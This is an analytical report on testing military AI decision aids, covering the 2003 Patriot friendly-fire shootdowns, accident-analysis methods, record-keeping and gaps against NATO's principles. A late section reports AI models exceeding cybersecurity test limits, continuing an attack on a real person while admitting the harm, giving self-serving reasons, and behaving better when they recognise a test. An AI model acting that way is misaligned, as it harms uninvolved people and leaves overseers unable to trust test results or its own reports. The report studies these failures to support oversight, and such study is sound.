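These are expert opinions, and some concern institutions more than methods. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expected politics inside each military to shape which testing practices it adopted. More audience members disagreed than agreed that human-centred testing of military AI involves measuring human performance, which suggests that much persuading remains. However, only a fifth of them worked mainly in testing.

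Test results also have to reach somebody who can act on them. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose a structure of four loops for this. In the governance loop, the slowest, officials set laws and principles. In the design loop, a project team decides on roles and requirements, and in the development loop it builds the system, trains people and checks the result. The operation loop covers preparing for a mission, carrying it out and reviewing it. Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones, and experience from the faster loops feeds back into the slower ones.

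In the case of the mislabelled trailers, analysts would get a warning the same day through the operation loop. Developers would add trailers to the training footage. Designers might require a list of new kinds of error with every update, and the ministry might decide that better accuracy alone never justifies a release.

Heijnen and colleagues also point out a neglected step between development and use, configuring a finished system for a particular mission, and say that methods for it are lacking. They were still trying out their approach on realistic cases, so it is a plan for organising the work, and there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm.

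The US Army has applied part of this idea by repeating user tests of Patriot when its software changes. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the user test of one software build began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken anything that worked before. That is too slow for an aid that changes every three months. Patriot's history also shows that repeated testing can leave the main human problem unsolved.

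### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its computer classified targets by programmed rules rather than a trained model, but its crews, like the image analyst, had to notice when a label was wrong.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared as a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query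 that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about what else was in the air. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

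The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at under ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew that could question the computer's classification in a minute mostly could not do so in ten seconds.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. In Hawley's 2017 account, radio interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The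 interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its investigation, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

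The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed much of the trouble to a mismatch between the Patriot system and the war it was used in. A largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, the board wrote in a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review. But in the 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to SpaceNews. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside nine real ones. The board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

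### What testers had missed

Hawley led the Army laboratory's study of why the shootdowns happened, at the request of a general who feared that crews had "absolute trust in automation". A series of operational tests had already revealed the classification errors, but developers had not fully fixed them and trainers had not taught crews about them. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, and Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption.

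Human factors specialists had worked on Patriot for about 20 years. Their early assessments dealt with controls, displays and the opinions of expert users, which was reasonable for a system that people operated by hand. As upgrades turned operators into supervisors of a machine, the specialists kept using the same methods. When human problems appeared in tests, people usually dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

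Several methods from earlier phases could have exposed the problems.

| What went wrong | Method that could have shown it |
|---|---|
| The crew accepted a false missile label | Simulated shift with planted misclassifications |
| An order to get ready caused a launch | STPA, by asking when the order would be unsafe |
| The director was unaware of the batteries' mode | SAGAT question about the mode |
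| The battery had no direct link to headquarters | EAST broken links |
| Pilots had no warning of a failed identification signal | Task analysis of feedback |
| The criteria did not suit the theatre | Analysis of the context of use |

The table was written with hindsight, and STPA and the broken-links method did not exist in 2003. But a simulated shift required no new theory, because the Army already knew which errors to plant. Hawley had also summarised the research on automation for the air defence community in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

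The Army improved the software and tested the new build with users in 2006. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still common in the test. The request to release the build mostly left out the human problems. Hawley identifies an administrative reason why such findings are not acted on. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager has to submit a plan to correct it, but the evaluator had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. Before monitoring begins, a project should therefore name someone who can order changes to training, staffing and procedures.

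Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question a classification. However, training was not much longer, and crews still moved on before becoming fully proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### AcciMap, CAST and HFACS

Investigators need a method that looks for causes beyond the last operator's action. AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, is a diagram with a row for each level of the system, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst places each contributing factor on its level and draws lines to show which factors influenced others. For the Tornado, one line would run from the untested assumption about operators, through training that taught the crew to trust the system, to the crew's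 decision to fire.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is Nancy Leveson's counterpart to STPA for accidents that have already happened. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, applies its nine steps to the Tornado. The analyst:

1. identifies the system and its hazards
2. states the safety constraints that should have prevented them
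3. draws the control structure, as in STPA
4. sets out the events
5. examines the equipment and the people at the scene
6. works up through each level of command, asking what people knew and why their decisions made sense to them
7. looks at communication across the whole structure
8. asks how the system drifted towards higher risk
9. makes recommendations.

In his fifth step, McCarthy shows that the battery depended on a single means of identifying aircraft, which failed. He also accepts that commanders could not remove one of the hazards, friendly aircraft within range of a missile battery, because the mission needed both. A project that used STPA during assessment already has a control structure to start from, and should update it without waiting for an accident.

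The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is quicker. The analyst sorts each cause into one of 19 categories, which cover unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation. This helps a force count causes across hundreds of incidents, but it shows less about how the causes of a single accident combined.

Different analysts often reach different results. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an Uber automated test vehicle and a pedestrian twice, four weeks apart. The median correlation between analysts, measured for ten of them, was 0.31 for AcciMap and 0.49 for CAST. With AcciMap, a typical analyst drew only 27% of the lines that another had drawn. Analysts also agreed only moderately with their own earlier work, averaging 0.49 for AcciMap and 0.47 for CAST.

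Real investigations would probably produce less agreement, because the participants received a list of contributing factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure, both of which investigators normally have to work out for themselves. But most participants rated their own expertise in the methods as low, and practised analysts might do better. CAST also produced more agreement in an earlier study of a Korean ferry disaster, with 65% overlap between analysts compared with 38% for AcciMap.

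An analysis can be wrong even when analysts agree on it. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis and found that neither method reached satisfactory validity. Both methods therefore rate *limited, limited, close*.

The evidence on the reliability of HFACS is mixed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 trained safety professionals classify 95 causes and also judged it reliable. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-wrote both papers. In a letter replying to such claims, Burnham, of the US Air Force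 Safety Center, counted only three studies that specifically tested agreement between raters, and two of them found HFACS unreliable. He added that, for this reason, the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps from October 2015. HFACS therefore rates *limited* for reliability.

As with error prediction, two investigators should therefore complete separate CAST analyses of a serious incident with the vehicle aid. If only one of them finds a particular cause, they should check it against the logs and interviews before anyone pays to fix it.

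### Records that must outlast the system

Investigators may have questions long after a system has gone, since courts sometimes hear war crimes cases decades later. Heijnen and colleagues adopt the philosophers' condition of "tracing", under which it must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. For the vehicle aid, that would require a ministry to keep:

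- each software version in a form that still runs, with its settings and the dates when each unit used it
- a description of the training footage and the known weaknesses of each version
- for every report, the video, label, confidence score, analyst's response and time, and who received it
- duty rosters, training records and the orders in force, including any instruction about rejecting labels
- the assurance case, with the name of whoever accepted each remaining doubt
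- release notes, incident reports and proof of who received them.

The last item is easy to overlook. If a supplier's warning about trailers never reached the ground station, the analyst who accepted a wrong label may bear little of the responsibility.

A ministry could keep all footage for a fixed period and extend that period for any shift linked to a death, a complaint or an attack. To save on storage costs, it will be tempted to keep only the video behind each report, which is about 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift (about 24 reports at 30 seconds each). But if the aid and the analyst both missed an armoured vehicle, there would be no report, and so no footage of the vehicle to examine. Lawyers should set the retention periods and security staff should control access, because the footage shows civilians who never agreed to be filmed.

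Some of these records belong to other people. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and acknowledged that its account would have been less accurate without American help. A buyer should secure similar access in the contract, before a supplier closes down or deletes an old model. Before the system leaves service, someone from outside the project should pick a report from its first year and try to establish who decided what, using what information and which version of the system. If they can't, the ministry may still be able to find the missing records while it can contact the people who made them.

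## What the methods leave unproven, principle by principle

Human factors methods measure what people see, understand and do. A project could run every trial and keep every record these methods call for without showing that its system meets NATO's six principles. The principles also depend on what the law requires, how the software works and whom its errors harm, and people in other fields have to supply the evidence on those questions.

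### Lawfulness

A trial can establish that an analyst has 30 seconds for each label and that about 7 of the 24 reports in a shift concern civilian vehicles. A lawyer needs these facts to judge whether a commander who acts on such a report has taken every feasible precaution, but they don't settle this legal question, which also depends on the urgency, the other sources available and the people near the target.

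Bruun and Goussac (2026), of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argue in *Collaboration without over reliance* that a ministry can't buy that judgement from its supplier. They point out that humanitarian law applies mainly to states, and that compliance depends on how and where a force uses a system as well as on its design. They also found few references to humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of several large suppliers. Those pages are weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know, but the finding supports Bruun and Goussac's advice that states keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims.

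The legal standard may also weaken gradually. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could decline as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. A trial could detect part of this. Commanders would assess the same incidents with and without the aid's confidence score and write down their reasons. Military lawyers would then mark those reasons without knowing who had seen a score. The trial might show that a score of 92 led commanders to ask fewer questions about nearby civilians, but the lawyers would still have to decide how many questions the law requires.

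The lawyers who review weapons depend in turn on engineers. They have to foresee a system's effects in normal use, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that unreliable performance and opaque software make this difficult.

### Responsibility and accountability

Human factors methods can show whether the corporal had the time, information and authority to reject a label, but they can't ensure that the right person answers for a mistake. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame often falls on the nearest operator, even when that person had little control. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

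One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so operators wrongly inferred it from another tank and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

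Certification can make this worse. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself, so if it goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

An assurance case could have the same effect. Suppose the case for the vehicle aid assumes that trained analysts reject 85% of wrong labels. With 49 wrong labels a shift, they would pass on about 1,500 false reports in 200 shifts. After a strike based on one of these reports, the ministry might blame the corporal on the grounds that the system had passed its tests, even though the ministry had accepted those errors when it accepted the system.

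Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press reported the case. Elish studied American perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often moral crumple zones occur.

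*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the international position that accountability cannot pass to machines. This rules out blaming the AI but doesn't identify who should be held accountable. Commanders and ministers have to decide that before the system enters service, by recording who accepted which error rate.

### Explainability and traceability

A prediction test shows whether analysts know when the aid is likely to fail, and a reconstruction exercise shows whether an investigator can follow one report through the logs. Neither can show that the logs are complete or that an explanation on the screen is true.

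*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical aid for submarine crews. The aid can't tell whether a boat is military or civilian, but a heatmap laid over the image indicates that a harpoon has raised the military score, which helps the crew recognise a fishing boat. A user trial could show that the heatmap improves the crew's decisions, but not that the harpoon really raised the score. An engineer could test that by editing the harpoon out of the picture and checking whether the score falls.

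Anneken and his co-authors also want transparency for each layer of a system and for the layers in combination, which they call highly challenging. For the vehicle aid, engineers would have to cut the power during a shift, break the radio link and reinstall an old version, then compare the log with a separate record of what happened. Security specialists would have to show that nobody can alter the log entries afterwards.

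### Reliability

Simulated shifts show how analysts perform in the settings the team has tested, but there are too few shifts to show that failures are rare. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

Unusual combinations of ordinary conditions are especially hard to cover in a trial. Suppose that heavy rain, a long convoy, an unfamiliar type of trailer and a broken radio link each affect one shift in ten. If they are unrelated, all four occur together in one shift in 10,000. A trial of 20 shifts would almost certainly not include that combination, but a force with ten ground stations working three shifts a day would meet it about once a year.

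Engineers can test the software in that combination, but most evidence of how tired corporals respond to it will have to come from records of real use.

### Governability

A planted-fault trial can show that an analyst turns off one aid in time, but not that this removes the effects of its errors elsewhere. Suppose the aid mislabels some lorries as military vehicles. One program uses its labels to rank reports for the intelligence cell, and another uses them to send more drones towards possible military vehicles. When the analyst turns the aid off, the ranking program still holds the false labels from the previous hour, and a second drone is already on its way with its own copy of the aid, which mislabels the same lorries.

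Testing the three programs separately would miss this problem, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as more systems are connected. Six systems form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. STPA can identify the dangerous connections, but only if somebody knows they exist.

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, add to the difficulty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and concludes that some behaviour appears only when systems work together and is then hard to trace to any one of them. Two outputs can each be valid and still conflict. When agents delegate to other agents, people also have less time to intervene. This is already a practical concern. The paper reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network,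 which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

The review warns against assuming human oversight just because an operator is present. It leaves others to test that oversight, because the tests require both human factors methods and a stable system against which to judge people's reliance. Engineers and human factors specialists will therefore have to produce this evidence together. Someone also needs authority over the whole network, which is difficult to arrange when the systems belong to different allies, since a British corporal, for example, can't turn off an American ranking program.

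### Bias mitigation

User trials sample users, but bias most affects the people in the vehicles. If 20 analysts each judge the same 50 vehicles, the team has 1,000 judgements but only 50 vehicles, so recruiting more analysts would not help. The team would need about 1,060 civilian vehicles from each of two regions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the aid mislabels 8% of them in one region and 5% in the other.

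A user trial can show whether analysts correct mistakes equally well in both regions. To measure the aid's own errors, data specialists need representative footage and reliable information about what each vehicle was. That information may be biased, because nobody corrects false reports in a district that patrols never visit. The unit's records may therefore show fewer errors there than in a district where patrols check.

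For language models, testers can measure bias without recruiting users. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark for regional bias and tolerance of civilian harm in military decisions. A benchmark can include far more situations than a user trial, but people who know the regions still have to judge whether the situations are realistic.

### Measures that nobody has validated on military AI

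No method in the earlier sections is graded *yes* for published trials with military AI. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises a symposium of 180 participants from 28 countries, calls for work to develop robust measures of human control.

A validation study might need fewer than 100 analysts. Researchers could take a measure during acceptance, such as each analyst's score on the prediction test, and compare it with the number of wrong labels the same analysts accepted over the next six months. Random checks of accepted labels would supply the error counts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, researchers would need about 47 analysts. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85, whom allies using the same aid could recruit between them. Measures on which analysts often disagree, such as error prediction, would need larger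 studies because inconsistent scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

### The people who connect the system

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that researchers and the public overlook integrators, the people who connect a new AI system to existing software, procedures and staff. After a failure, people usually blame the design or the user. NATO's 2021 summary also largely overlooks integrators. It refers throughout to developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability.

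Their historical example is the Battle of Midway. The Japanese code system was secure on paper, but staff reused a codeword for the island, which helped American codebreakers identify the target. Müller and his co-authors consider this a failure of integration, since better training and procedures would have prevented it.

A small change by the integrator can invalidate a good test result. Suppose a contractor installing the vehicle aid hides all military labels with a confidence score below 60 to keep the screen clear. This removes 20 wrong labels per shift but also 5 correct ones, so the analyst sees labels on 13 of the 20 military vehicles rather than 18. The supplier measured the software's accuracy before the change, and users in a usability test would probably find the emptier screen easier to use. The project should therefore repeat its main trial on the installed system and name the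 integrator in the assurance case.

Müller and colleagues focus mainly on AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Integrators of these systems may have only a handful of users to test with, and those users can overrule or dismiss the integrators. Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training, minimum standards and regular discussions with users, and set out ten areas of responsibility, from defining the problem to planning for emergencies. These suggestions are sensible, but they do not test whether the suggestions prevent failures.

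### General-purpose models and test recognition

NATO's reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", and the vehicle aid has one. In its revised strategy, NATO distinguishes such narrow AI from frontier models that can do many complex tasks. A general-purpose model on the same screen could label a lorry, summarise the night's traffic, draft the report and answer the corporal's questions, such as which driver looks hostile, but no test plan could cover everything she might ask.

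Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented test practices don't support broad claims about how a system built from agents will behave. Narrower claims, such as those about a mission with fixed limits, are possible as methods mature. An agent that stores memories can change without an update, so they recommend setting conditions under which a test result expires and naming someone to manage the remaining uncertainty.

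A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a live internet connection while testing its cybersecurity skills. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

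The institute then replayed the most serious case in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). With all 16 in place, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Its stated reasons for believing that the target was simulated were often invalid, and the invalid ones always favoured continuing. For a project that buys such a model, the model's answers about its own limits are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and even a complete log of its reasoning could mislead an investigator.

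In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models went beyond their limits much less often, but they also recognised more often that the scenarios were testing alignment, which is whether a model reliably acts as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Their study covered only cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards off, and relied heavily on what the models wrote, so its failure rates are weak evidence about military decision aids. But the same doubt would apply to an acceptance trial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 299 successful trials are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

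Armed forces should also worry about a model that mistakes a real operation for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. A military agent used in hundreds of exercises might make a similar mistake.

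Human factors trials can't resolve this. Engineers and independent testers have to compare the model's behaviour in trials with its behaviour in service, and limit what the model can do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise requires AISI's own test environments to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Better methods, human judgement or restrictions

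Many engineers expect better methods to close most of these gaps. In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), all four from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, call for documents that describe each model's limits and biases, design based on people's values, and software that overrides a model when its output breaks a limit. Their example is an automatic system, carried by F-16 fighters since 2014, that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots, without depending on an alert operator. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that proponents of military AI also expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. If the proponents are right, delaying its adoption also leads to deaths.

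The ground is much easier to define than a civilian vehicle, so success with the ground does not imply success with vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* criticizes the belief that technology can fix the problems of decision aids. The case for better methods would be much stronger if trial scores predicted the errors analysts later made in service. If several well-run studies found no such relationship, a ministry would have little reason to keep paying for the same measures.

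For some principles, better measurement may not help. The law forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. With more data, a commander can better estimate how likely it is that a lorry carries civilians, but must still judge what likelihood is acceptable for a given advantage. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes ethical measures for testing AI in simulations, but leaves principles that have no measure for the commander to judge.

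Evidence can still show how much room there is for judgement. A ministry could give 30 lawyers and commanders the same 40 cases with the same facts. If they nearly always agreed, the ministry could turn that part of the judgement into a requirement, though agreement wouldn't prove them right, since people with the same training can share a mistake. If they often disagreed, any pass mark would hide a moral choice that someone should make openly. Even where judgement is needed, a project still has to measure error rates, because commanders can't judge well without them.

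Campaigners go further and argue that forces should not use AI in ways that nobody can assure. The campaign group Article 36 wants rules to stop AI systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The people in a mislabelled lorry never accepted the risk, and nobody can undo their deaths, so it is reasonable to ask those who want to use the system to prove that it is safe enough. A restriction can also be easier to check than the AI itself. For example, an auditor does not need to understand a neural network to check whether every strike had a second, independent source. The institute's findings make the case for restrictions stronger for general-purpose agents than for a narrow aid with no link to a weapon.

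Restrictions also have drawbacks. Unaided analysts mistake buses for armoured vehicles too, and they may miss more threats to friendly troops than analysts with the aid. New international rules might need a new forum, because the talks on autonomous weapons have barely covered the issues that decision aids raise. In 2025 SIPRI recommended that states consider whether a separate process is necessary.

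The case for restricting the vehicle aid would be weaker if an independent year-long count showed that units using the aid reported fewer civilian vehicles as military, and missed no more military vehicles, than units watching similar footage without it. The case would be stronger if auditors found that commanders under pressure often attacked without waiting for the second source.
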